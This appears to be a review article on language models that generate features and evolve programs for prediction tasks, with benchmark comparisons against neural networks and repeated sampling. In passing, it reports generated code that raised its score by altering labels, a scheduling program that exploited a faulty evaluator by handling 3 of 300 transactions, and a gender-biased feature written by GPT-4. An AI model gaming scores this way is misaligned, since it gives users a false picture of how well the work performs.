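Most language model configurations took about a tenth of autofeat's time. Repeated refinement and evolution used roughly ten times as many tokens as a single reasoning chain. When Hao and colleagues let the single-chain method run until it had used as many tokens as the refinement method, more than 140,000, it reached a higher validation gain. Adding the history of earlier features to the prompt used more tokens without reliably improving the result. Removing the step that filters out weak columns cut the validation gain by 40 percent, while removing both the descriptions and the example rows cut it by 17 percent.

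The tic-tac-toe result recurs on one of the large tables, which contains about a million poker hands. Each hand is described by the suits and ranks of its five cards, and the task is to name the type of hand. With features written as Python code, the random forest's accuracy rose from 74 percent to almost 100. Simple formulas did worse because they cannot easily express the rules of poker. But no configuration improved AutoGluon by more than 0.2 points on this table, probably because AutoGluon had already learned the rules from so many examples.

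### Tables the model may have seen

Almost all of these benchmarks use public tables, so memorisation is a concern, as it was for LLEGO and CLIPPER. A model may have memorised the rows, or its training data may have included notebooks in which people discuss which features helped. Either would improve its benchmark score but would not help with a lender's private data.

Küken and colleagues used three of other researchers' tests to check whether models had memorised rows. In the row completion test, the model sees consecutive rows and has to write the next one. In the feature completion test, it has to fill in a missing value, and in the first token test, it only has to begin the next row correctly. Each test had 25 prompts, and they dropped a table if any model got at least half of a test's prompts right. Eight of 35 tables failed, including two that Hollmann and colleagues used for CAAFE,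 though with different models.

That count makes the evidence of memorisation look stronger than it is. Six of the eight tables failed only the first-token test, with 13 to 15 correct answers, and such scores could come from guessing when a column has few common values. GPT-4o-mini completed 23 of 25 rows of a table of car ratings, but the standard file lists every combination of six properties in order, so a model could continue the pattern without having memorised anything. Passing the tests doesn't rule out prior knowledge, as a model might know from notebooks which features work on a table without being able to recite its rows.

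None of these experiments measures how much memorisation adds to the gains. A comparison within the CAAFE benchmark comes closest. Four of its 14 tables appeared on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended, and downloading them requires accepting an agreement. GPT-4's features improved results on all four, by 0.004 on average. The average for the older tables was 0.003, leaving out tic-tac-toe and the balance scale, whose descriptions contained the answer. The comparison gives no sign that memorisation inflated the gains, but both averages are so small that such an effect could hardly have shown up. Hiding column names raised CLIPPER's error by about a point, but it removes useful knowledge along with any memorised data, so it cannot separate their effects.

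### A readable feature in an unreadable model

Anyone can read the line that computes the repayment share, but with LightGBM's default settings the result goes into 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each, along with the original columns. A reader can work out that E's share is 0.50 but not how the trees use it. The trees might not use it at all, or they might predict lower risk at 0.50 than at 0.45 for people with short loans. TabPFN is even further from a readable program, because its network processes the training table together with the new case for each prediction. Adding the feature therefore doesn't make the whole system more simulatable.

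Reading the features still helps users check what goes into the model. Hollmann and colleagues made up a small table of names in which the men were doctors and the women were nurses, and GPT-4 wrote a feature that tested whether a name ends in "a". GPT-4's comment gave gender bias in the professions as the reason, so a user who read it before running the code could reject the feature. Hao and colleagues found that some generated code raised its score by altering the labels, which a careful reader can also catch.

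The comments are less reliable than the code. In the tic-tac-toe run that Hollmann and colleagues present, the comment recommends a feature for predicting whether o has won, but the task was to predict whether x had won. The feature still raised the score and was kept. Some features are also difficult to check by hand. For example, checking an applicant's income rank within their town requires data for everyone else in the town. The preference for simple operations that Küken and colleagues criticise is an advantage here, since anyone can check a ratio of two columns.

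A reader can follow the whole prediction of a logistic regression, since it adds up the columns with a fixed weight for each. With GPT-4's features, it reached 0.769 in the CAAFE benchmark, below both a random forest (0.782) and TabPFN (0.798) without new features. But CAAFE chose the features to suit TabPFN, so logistic regression might do better with features chosen for it.

Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, design features for a simple predictor from the start. They consider features like CAAFE's often hard for experts to interpret, so GPT-5.2 writes yes-or-no rules in Python about start-up founders, such as whether a founder attended a top-50 university and has already sold a company or taken one public. The method keeps a rule only if it matches between 1 and 50 percent of the founders and the matching founders succeed significantly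 more often than average. Logistic regression then gives each remaining rule a weight, and an investor can list the rules behind any prediction.

Of the 4,500 founders in the data, 9 percent succeeded. Among the founders the program selected, 37.5 percent succeeded, compared with 30 percent among those GPT-4o selected when it judged founders directly. But the program found only about a tenth of the successful founders, and it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on a combined measure that favours precision, 25.0 against 25.7. Its precision is also probably overestimated, because Mahesh and colleagues chose the rules using the outcomes of all 4,500 founders and held some founders out only when fitting the weights.

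## Head-to-head tests against neural networks

A single pixel, letter of DNA or chess square carries very little information, whereas a column of a table is usually meaningful by itself. Researchers usually train neural networks on such raw inputs because the networks can learn useful combinations of them. Poesia and Sampaio tested whether code written by a language model can combine the inputs usefully instead. In their models, called LeaPR, a random forest of 500 trees makes the prediction from the outputs of up to 1,000 feature functions.

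### Two ways to build a set of features

Poesia and Sampaio's first algorithm, F2, adapts FunSearch to write features. In each of 100 rounds, it trains a random forest on all the features so far and measures each feature's importance by adding up how much the splits on it reduce the variation in the labels across all the trees. It then prompts the language model for ten more features, showing it the code and importance scores of the most important features and a random selection of the others. In one chess prompt with ten features, the difference in how many squares each side's pieces attack had an importance of 0.329, the material difference had 0.199, and a measure of pressure on the kings had 0.005.

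F2 scores all the features again in every round. If it scored each feature only once, by how much it improved the forest when added, the first few would get high scores that no later feature could match, however good, because they improve a forest with almost no features.

The second algorithm, D-ID3, is based on ID3, an early method for growing decision trees. In each of up to 1,000 rounds, it picks the leaf that accounts for the most training error and asks the language model for features that would help split it. The prompt lists the conditions on the path to the leaf and shows some of the cases there with their labels. One chess prompt described positions that met three conditions, one of which was that White was less than three points of material ahead. Its examples included a position where White had a 15 percent chance of winning and another where the chance was 50 percent, and the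 model had to write code that would separate such cases.

D-ID3 then tests the new features, along with those it generated for nodes higher up on the same path, and splits the leaf with the best one. The features become more specific as the tree grows. One late chess feature adds up how close each side's pawns are to promotion and gives extra weight to passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop. At the end, Poesia and Sampaio discard the tree and train a random forest on the features it used.

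### Chess

The models predicted the probability that White would win from positions in online games. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, supplied the correct answers. Poesia and Sampaio also used each model to choose moves, by evaluating the position after every legal move and picking the best, and counted how often the model's choice matched Stockfish's. They compared LeaPR with a 270-million-parameter Transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The error in the table is the square root of the average squared difference from Stockfish's probability, so 0.16 means about 16 percentage points.

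| Predictor | Training positions | Error | Best move found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random moves | none | | 11.4% |
| Random forest on the 64 squares | 200,000 | 0.248 | 14.5% |
| F2, GPT-4o-mini | 200,000 | 0.163 | 16.7% |
| F2, GPT-5-mini | 200,000 | 0.169 | 31.4% |
| D-ID3, GPT-4o-mini | 200,000 | 0.156 | 17.2% |
| D-ID3, GPT-5-mini | 200,000 | 0.160 | 33.5% |
| Transformer | 50 million | 0.161 | 30.3% |

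The best LeaPR models did about as well as a network trained on 250 times as many positions. Their 3.2-point lead in move accuracy could be luck, because the test used only 1,000 held-out positions. The model with the lowest error in evaluating positions was poor at choosing moves, probably because choosing a move means comparing positions that differ by a single move. The material difference, for example, helps a lot in evaluating a position but very little in choosing a move, because it is the same after every move that captures nothing.

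The random forest given only the squares did badly, so the features account for nearly all of LeaPR's success. They contain knowledge that the Transformer had to learn from its training positions. GPT-5-mini's training data included a great deal of writing about chess, and the functions it wrote could call a chess library that lists the legal moves and the attackers of any square, whereas the Transformer received only the position as a line of text.

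### Images and text

LeaPR did worse on images. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothes in the same format. The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

| Predictor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetV2 (neural network) | 98.8 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-50 (neural network) | 98.7 | 89.5 |
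| D-ID3, GPT-5-mini | 96.9 | 88.5 |
| Random forest on the pixels | 95.6 | 88.3 |
| D-ID3, GPT-4o-mini | 93.7 | 83.8 |
| F2, GPT-5-mini | 92.5 | 85.8 |
| F2, GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 80.3 |

Three of the four LeaPR models did worse than an ordinary random forest that used the raw pixels without a language model. The best one beat that forest by 1.3 points on digits and by only 0.2 on clothes. It made about two and a half times as many mistakes on digits as the better network. The digit and clothing benchmarks are among the easiest for images, and Poesia and Sampaio say they generally serve only as sanity checks for computer vision models.

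D-ID3 gave the language model the names of the classes in a leaf but no pictures, yet the model still wrote some sensible features. For a leaf of mostly fives and eights, GPT-5-mini wrote one that counts the inked pixels with only one inked neighbour. These are the ends of strokes, and an eight has few of them because its lines form closed loops.

The text task was to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an essay, story or news article. The four LeaPR models had F1 scores between 97.7 and 98.8, compared with 98.1 for the neural network RoBERTa and 99.0 for Ghostbuster, a specialised detector that also uses neural networks. LeaPR roughly matched the networks, though the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts.

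Poesia and Sampaio used SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features, to find which features the best model relied on. One of the top three was the fraction of quotation marks that are curly instead of straight. Human writers used either only curly quotes or only straight ones, perhaps because of their device settings, while the chatbots often mixed the two. The comment in the code instead describes curly quotes as a sign of published or edited text. Another top feature was the share of the text inside parentheses, and almost every text with more than 10 percent was written by a person.

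Reading these features shows that the detector depends partly on typing habits. If a student pasted a chatbot's essay into a program that makes all the quotes curly, the first feature would point towards a human author. A neural detector might depend on the same quirk, but its owner would find this much harder to discover.

### A bird on the wrong background

The same kind of inspection can explain a particular mistake. The Waterbird data set contains photographs of land birds and water birds, and some of the land birds appear against water. A classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. In validation, the LeaPR model from F2 and GPT-5-mini correctly classified all the land birds on land but only 84 percent of those on water.

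Poesia and Sampaio examined the first land bird that the model had mistaken for a water bird. The three most influential features measured how colourful the centre of the picture is, how blue it is compared with green, and how much of it is green. According to their comments, the last two detect vegetation. The model also had features meant to describe the bird, such as the share of reddish pixels in the centre, but the forest made little use of them.

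The model still learned the wrong thing, but its readable features made the fault easy to identify. The owner could delete the vegetation features and retrain the forest, which takes far less work than collecting new photographs. Poesia and Sampaio did not try this, so it is unclear how much it would reduce the error.

### Fifty thousand lines of readable code

One LeaPR chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of code to compute its features. Each function is short and has a comment, so a programmer who knows chess could follow any one of them. But nobody could simulate the whole model by hand, because a single prediction can require computing up to 1,000 features and making up to 25,000 comparisons across 500 trees.

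This is why Poesia and Sampaio needed SHAP values, which people also use to explain neural networks. The values rank the features behind a prediction but don't show how the trees combine them. In LeaPR, the ranked features have names and code, so a reader learns that "vegetation" mattered instead of seeing a patch of highlighted pixels.

### One small tree for DNA

A single tree with good features would be much easier to follow. Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) tested this on DNA, a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*. One line of code can check whether a sequence contains TATA anywhere, but a tree that tests one position at a time needs many splits to cover all the places where TATA could start. In their experiment, CART grew deep trees that fitted the training sequences but did badly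 on new ones.

Their system, DEFT, resembles D-ID3. At each leaf, GPT-4o proposes ten features based on the task and the path to the leaf. Over 20 rounds, it receives the candidates with their Gini scores and writes new ones, some to try different ideas and others to refine the best. The first set of candidates also includes the single positions, so a split can never be worse on the training data than the one CART would choose at the same leaf. DEFT uses the finished tree, which has at most six levels, as the predictor.

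The three tasks are to predict whether the enzyme that copies genes into RNA pauses at the middle of a sequence, whether a sequence is a promoter (a region where copying starts), and whether it is an enhancer (a region that raises a gene's activity). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Pausing | Promoters | Enhancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CART, counts of letter pairs | 75.0 | 79.3 | 67.4 |
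| XGBoost, counts of letter pairs | 75.9 | 82.2 | 77.7 |
| DEFT | 86.9 | 83.3 | 76.7 |
| Convolutional network | 86.8 | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| Transformer | 87.6 | 83.5 | 70.4 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 88.5 | 87.2 | 77.1 |

On the first two tasks, one small tree came within a point of the accuracy of the two networks that learned from the same sequences. The enhancer results are weak evidence because the test set had only 282 sequences. Accuracy also slightly overstates how well the tree does compared with the networks. On the pausing task, the networks were better at ranking sequences by likelihood, with an average precision of 0.93 to 0.94 compared with 0.91 for DEFT. A small tree has few leaves, so it gives many sequences the same score and can't rank them against each other.

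A biologist can work out a DEFT prediction by hand. In one tree for the pausing task, the first split tests whether at least a quarter of the letters in positions 20 to 49 are G, and a candidate for the next split tests for a G at position 50 followed by a T. With three such tests per sequence, a tree three levels deep reached 85.6 percent on new sequences, close to the convolutional network's result.

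Part of the reason is that DEFT's prompts require each feature to be simple, intuitive to a biologist and relevant to the task. When Huynh and colleagues removed these instructions, accuracy rose from 76.2 to 81.0 percent with a single split and from 85.6 to 86.7 percent with three levels. The feature at the root combines ten numbers: the density of G in six segments before the pause site, a check for G at the site itself, and the density of three letters in three segments after it. Much of the complexity has moved from the tree into the feature, so a cap on the tree's depth no longer limits how hard it is to simulate.

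DEFT took about six minutes per split. *LLMGEN* also works on gene regulation, but evolves a complete prediction program with a loop like FunSearch's. To speed up the search, it seeds the population with features identified as important by attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input affects a prediction. It reports short rules that are competitive with deep learning and include known DNA motifs.

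### Whole programs for events and time series

In *EVIL*, Berghaus (2026) evolved complete predictors with no trees. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini wrote the programs through OpenEvolve, in Python that could use only NumPy, a library for calculations on arrays. Each search ran for 100 rounds, took between 14 and 37 minutes and cost less than a dollar. A neural network normally needs training on each new data set, but Berghaus wanted one program per task that would work on any data set after reading some examples from it.

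The first task is to predict when the next event in a sequence will happen and what type it will be. Suppose a door sensor records "open" and "close". The evolved program counts how often each type follows each other type, and finds that "close" nearly always follows "open". It predicts the time by blending the most recent gaps between events with the average gap after events of the same type as the latest one.

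On a data set of taxi events, the program predicted the type of the next event correctly 91 percent of the time, the same as the best networks, and predicted its timing slightly better. On predictions of the next five events, scored by their distance from the true sequence, it was barely ahead of the best network on taxis (4.05 against 4.08) and retweets (15.56 against 15.65), but behind on Stack Overflow (11.65 against 10.35) and Amazon (10.93 against 9.48). The program took 5 seconds on one core of a laptop chip, while a pre-trained network took 16 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

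Berghaus also tested the program on hospital records with 75 types of event, although the search had used data with no more than 22 types. The program predicted the type correctly 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 85.5 percent for the best of five networks trained on those records. It predicted the timing less accurately than two of the networks did. A second version, evolved only on artificial data, predicted the type correctly 83.1 percent of the time, which was lower than all five networks.

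The second task is to estimate from occasional observations how fast a system switches between states, such as an ion channel opening and closing. The evolved program counts how often the system leaves each state and divides by the time spent there, so a channel that closes 8 times in 40 milliseconds of being open gets a closing rate of 0.2 per millisecond. This is the textbook estimate when every switch is visible. The search had to find it and adapt it to imperfect observations by adding some smoothing and filtering. Simulations from the program's estimates matched the data better than those from two neural methods on three of four systems, and all three methods tied on the fourth.

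The third task is to fill in missing values in a time series. When random individual values were missing, the program had the lowest error on four of eight data sets, and a network did on each of the other four. The program fills short gaps by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring values, and Berghaus notes that simple interpolation often does well on such data. The comparison does not include plain interpolation, so it is hard to tell how much the evolutionary search added.

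Straight-line interpolation fails when a whole stretch is missing, so the program instead looks earlier in the series for a passage that resembles the moments before the gap and copies what came next. On recordings of human movement, its average error was 3.34, about twice the 1.61 of a network trained on more than two million simulated systems. The errors varied widely for all the methods, which makes this comparison less certain. Berghaus concludes that methods with learned knowledge of how systems move have an advantage on such gaps.

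Most of the baseline figures come from earlier papers instead of new runs under identical conditions. However, Berghaus helped to develop the pre-trained networks in the comparison, and so was unlikely to have set them up badly through unfamiliarity.

### Predicting choices by people and animals

Psychologists wrote small programs to predict behaviour long before language models existed. Suppose a rat chooses between two levers again and again, and the chance of a reward from each lever drifts over time. A common kind of model keeps a value for each lever and updates it after every choice:

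new value = old value + rate × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.3 and an old value of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the value to 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65, so the model predicts the rat is more likely to press that lever again. Recurrent neural networks, which process the choices in order and keep a running memory, tend to predict behaviour more accurately. But the memory is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so it does not give psychologists a theory.

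Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used FunSearch to evolve such programs. For each of three species, including humans, the evolved programs predicted behaviour on a reward-learning task better than the best existing cognitive model. Experts wrote those existing models, which are easier to beat than a recurrent network. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* argues that handcrafted models miss much of the richness of behaviour even in the narrow tasks they were built for. Castro and colleagues value the programs mainly as hypotheses, since a psychologist can read one and design an experiment to test it.

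Programs like these contain numbers that differ between individuals, such as the rate of 0.3. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) handles them with two nested searches. AlphaEvolve changes the structure of a program that predicts moves in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors, and an inner search fits the numbers to the data for each program, so a program with a good structure isn't rejected because the language model guessed the wrong rate. But every extra number raises the risk of overfitting. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) periodically removes redundant numbers during its search.

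### How the amount of data changes the result

The chess result depends on how much data the network gets. Poesia and Sampaio trained it on no more than 50 million positions because of the cost. Other researchers had trained the same Transformer on 500 million positions, and it found Stockfish's best move 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.5 percent for the best LeaPR model. A version trained to rate moves directly, using about 15 billion examples, reached 63.5 percent and played at grandmaster level. LeaPR's forests barely improved when trained on more than 200,000 positions.

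A likely reason is that each forest uses a fixed set of features. More data can improve the thresholds in the trees, but it cannot add a concept that none of the 1,000 functions expresses. In principle, D-ID3 could keep writing functions, but each round needs another request to a language model, and computing the features already takes most of the running time. Runs took between 5 and 24 hours on an ordinary computer and cost at most $5. The functions also take only the raw input and cannot use one another's outputs, while each layer of a neural network builds on the one before it. Poesia and Sampaio think their models will need features built on other features to compete in more complex domains.

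With little data, the language model's knowledge gives programs an advantage, but a pre-trained network can have the same advantage. The Nucleotide Transformer has about 500 million parameters and was trained on large collections of DNA before Huynh and colleagues adapted it to their tasks. It beat DEFT by 1.6 points on pausing, with 4,000 training sequences, and by 3.9 points on promoters, with about 27,000. The amount of data may not explain the larger gap, because the two tasks differ in other ways too.

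Pre-training helps less when the training data does not resemble the new data. Berghaus's event network was trained on 14.4 million artificial events, in which types rarely alternated, although they often do in the taxi data. Without further training, it correctly predicted the next type of taxi event 52 percent of the time. The program evolved on 72,000 artificial events from the same source was right 91 percent of the time, because it counts the transitions in whatever data it receives. After further training on taxi data, the network also reached 91 percent.

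Programs kept up with networks on tasks where people already have words for the relevant features, such as material in chess, the share of G in a stretch of DNA, or the rate at which a channel closes. They fell behind on long gaps in recordings of movement and on images, where a language model can describe the digit 8 but has trouble turning the description into operations on pixels. Berghaus suggests using evolved programs as a simple baseline to check whether a more complex network is worth having.

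## Controlled comparisons with repeated sampling and random search

Poesia and Sampaio, Berghaus, and Castro and colleagues all got their programs from searches that show a language model earlier attempts and their scores. These searches also query the model many times, about a million in FunSearch's case, and that many attempts will produce some good programs by luck. A good result therefore doesn't show that the islands, clusters and choice of parents helped. Testing that requires comparing the search with repeated sampling on the same budget, where the same model writes many independent programs and the best is kept.

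### The best of n programs

If each program that a model writes has a probability p of being good enough, n independent programs include at least one good one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, that probability is 63 percent for 100 programs and 95 percent for 300. An evolutionary search that usually needs 300 programs to find a good one is therefore no better than independent sampling.

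The formula assumes that p stays the same because every program comes from the same prompt and settings, and that the evaluator can identify a good program. It also needs a separate p for each task. If p is 0.02 on half the tasks and zero on the other half, the average is 0.01, but no number of samples will solve more than half the tasks. A very small p is almost as bad as zero, since at one in a million it takes three million programs to have a 95 percent chance of finding a good one.

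Feedback can do much better than repeated sampling when a good program needs several improvements. Suppose a spam filter needs two changes, and the model makes each one in 1 attempt out of 100. Both appear together in about 1 attempt out of 10,000. A search that keeps the first improvement it finds needs about 50 attempts to get either change and 100 more to add the other. But this works only if the first change raises the score by itself. In the task with ten secret positions, a program that has nine of them correct still scores no better than chance, so a search has no partial improvement to keep. Feedback can also make results worse by keeping the search on a program that no small change will improve.

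### What feedback costs

A prompt with feedback is longer because it includes earlier programs and their scores. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reanalyses 600 logged runs of three search strategies on five optimisation tasks. One proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about as many as six independent samples. A comparison with equal numbers of programs therefore gives repeated sampling about a sixth as many tokens.

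In the example with p = 0.01, the budget for 100 evolved programs would produce 600 independent ones, and at least one of those would be good 99.8 percent of the time. To match that, feedback would have to raise each evolved program's chance of being good from 1 percent to 5.9 percent. When the reanalysis matched the methods by tokens, evolution's lead was 5 percent or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task.

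One of the five tasks, transaction scheduling, also had a faulty evaluator. The best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. A larger budget makes it easier for any method to find such a program.

### Studies in which feedback won

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*. They compared FunSearch, EoH and a similar method, ReEvo, with a minimal search of their own. The minimal search prompts the model to write a new heuristic based on the best one so far, and keeps the new one if it scores higher. The four tasks were a problem about sets of vectors, two kinds of bin packing, and finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

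For repeated sampling, they showed GPT-3.5 the starting heuristic and asked for up to 100,000 new ones. The minimal search did better on average with only 500 requests. Both prompts contain a single heuristic, so each request should use a similar number of tokens, and any difference in tokens is too small to explain the gap. The comparison slightly understates repeated sampling because it shows the top 1 and 5 percent of the sampled heuristics, when a user would keep only the best one. But the best one also improved very little as the number of requests grew.

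Larger models didn't help either. The best of 10,000 heuristics from GPT-4 was on average 4.4 percent short of the best known results, and the best from StarCoder, a much smaller model, was 4.2 percent short. These are all old models, and p may be much higher for current ones. The four search methods also differed less consistently than one would expect from their designs. EoH was best at finding short routes, but no method was best on every task, and the minimal search was competitive on all of them except one kind of bin packing.

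Feedback helped in two recent studies. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolves readable programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals from Claude Haiku 4.5. Evolution kept improving with more proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. The comparison matched the number of proposals rather than tokens, so differences in token use may account for part of evolution's lead.

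*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) evolves code that determines what a learning agent observes and which rewards it receives. On the harder of its two grid-world tasks, agents trained with the evolved code succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with an average of 0.8 percent for 30 independently sampled programs. The best of the 30 fell far short of the evolved code on all four tasks. Thirty samples would include at least one good program 96 percent of the time if one in ten were good, but only 26 percent of the time if one in a hundred were. The result therefore shows that good interfaces are rare, but a few hundred samples might still have found one.

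### Two simple baselines for $20

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods. The first is repeated sampling, with 2,000 programs per problem. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. It starts from scratch after ten such rounds, and six starts produce 1,200 programs. It selects programs by score only at the end, when the user keeps the best one.

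The comparison used nine of the mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In each, a program outputs a list of numbers, such as the centres and radii of 26 circles, and the evaluator checks the list and computes a score. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and the same short prompt without expert hints, with a budget of $20 per problem. The budget for the AlphaEvolve results is unknown but was probably much larger.

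| Problem (better direction) | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
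| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distances among 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
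| 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Repeated sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on two problems, ShinkaEvolve did so on three, and sequential sampling did so on four.

These counts include ties. Repeated sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Both wins were on problems where all three methods did worse than the older record, and they did far worse on the kissing number. Sequential sampling did better against ShinkaEvolve, with four wins, two ties and three losses, and it equalled AlphaEvolve on the Heilbronn problem.

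ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost, so its own luck affects every comparison. To estimate how luck affects repeated sampling, Gideoni and colleagues counted the programs, c, that matched ShinkaEvolve among all n they had generated. A smaller budget that buys k programs then succeeds with probability

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. This is the best-of-n formula for drawing without replacement. If 20 of 2,000 programs match, 100 draws include one of them 64 percent of the time, against 63 percent in the simpler formula. By this kind of estimate, both baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve at smaller budgets too. They also ran faster, taking one to three hours per problem instead of about ten, because a computer can test independent programs in parallel.

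### The prompt and the problem

Gideoni and colleagues then ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, three times with its usual prompt and three times with the short one. With the usual prompt, which includes hints such as placing circles strategically at the corners, it found the best known packing in all three runs. With the short prompt, it did so in one. Six runs are very few. If the prompt made no difference and the four successes fell at random among the six runs, all three runs with the usual prompt would succeed one time in five.

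Other evidence supports the idea that the prompt affects the results. When the two baselines received ShinkaEvolve's hints, their results worsened to 2.626 for repeated sampling and 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make and the other methods may not. In an earlier test, repeated sampling with a different helpful prompt, which included an exact function for computing the largest possible radii, matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing in 1,000 samples. When one method has a better prompt, a comparison may therefore measure the difference between the prompts rather than the methods.

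Changing how the problem was formulated had a larger effect than changing the method. In the uncertainty inequality, a program chooses the coefficients of a function, and the evaluator computes a bound from that function. Gideoni and colleagues allowed four more coefficients and rescaled the polynomials to reduce rounding errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482. With the old formulation, automated search had lowered the bound from the human record of 0.3523 to 0.3521, about a twentieth of the gain from the new formulation.

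Restricting the problem so that no circle could have a radius above 0.1 had the opposite effect, and all three methods stopped at 2.514. Kravatskiy and colleagues provide similar evidence from a different change. With the same evolutionary settings and time limit, their separate functions for creating, improving and disturbing a packing gave a hexagon of side 3.9245, compared with 3.9296 when the model wrote the whole optimiser.

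### Scores that contain luck

Gideoni and colleagues also tested the search methods on designing agent scaffolds. Scores on this task are noisy, whereas a given packing of circles always gets the same score. A scaffold is a program that answers a question by calling a language model several times, so unlike a transparent classifier, it still needs the model whenever someone uses it. The search methods scored each scaffold three times on 30 questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the final test used the 2025 questions.

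The best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, as with the coin-tossing spam filters. Among 50 scaffolds that are each right half the time, the best will typically score about 62 percent on 90 questions. In the experiment, every scaffold that a search had selected lost more than 10 points between the two years. A hand-written scaffold that asks the model each question several times and takes the most common answer lost about 5 points, and it beat all the selected ones on the 2025 questions.

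When Gideoni and colleagues scored the scaffolds three times, repeated sampling seemed to be the best search method. When they scored them ten times, its lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared, and a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of the repeated-sampling scaffold with probability 0.49. They then changed how they selected a scaffold from repeated sampling, scoring all of them cheaply and retesting the top 20 percent with more repetitions. This method found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote among ten answers, and they estimate that it costs half as much as testing every scaffold thoroughly.

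### Heuristics and machine learning competitions

The ten hard optimisation tasks in ALE-Bench LITE are closer to loading vans. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 50 programs per task, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. The researchers suggest two reasons: ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a program instead of rewriting it, and it works strictly in sequence, so it can commit early to a poor approach. The result may not hold for longer runs, because a search limited to 50 programs has little chance to build on its discoveries.

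Gideoni and colleagues compared repeated sampling and sequential sampling with AIDE, a code evolution system designed for Kaggle competitions, on ten such competitions. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor to produce a machine learning program. Repeated sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two competitions, and sequential sampling did so on six. Almost no program ran without errors at first, so both baselines were allowed to use the error messages to repair their code, which means that even the independent samples depended on some feedback.

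### Hill Sampling

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, think that the baselines of Gideoni and colleagues are too weak and that a simple, slightly different method is better. Hill Sampling keeps one program, the incumbent. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 independent edits of it, and the best edit replaces the incumbent if it scores at least as high. Accepting ties lets the search drift among equally good programs. The method has no archive, crossover or mechanism for preserving variety.

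The experiments compared Hill Sampling with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program. They used a different open model for each of three problems, with the same number of completions and three runs per method. On circle packing, Hill Sampling was clearly better. On Erdős' problem, repeated sampling did well on average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best. On sums and differences of sets, all the methods reached the same top score.

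In its best circle-packing run, Hill Sampling took 14 rounds of 512 edits and under five hours on eight GPUs. It reached 2.6359830849, which Beck and colleagues call a record among published methods. The previous record was 2.6359830774, so the gain is less than one part in a hundred million. The more useful finding is that a 20-billion-parameter open model in such a simple loop matched elaborate systems that used larger models.

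Beck and colleagues write that the simple baselines are worse on the three problems they tested themselves. The published figures support this for circle packing and Erdős' problem, but not for sums and differences of sets. On that last problem, repeated sampling scored 1.1237 for Gideoni and colleagues, while Hill Sampling and ShinkaEvolve both scored 1.1095. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Beck and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter open model, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

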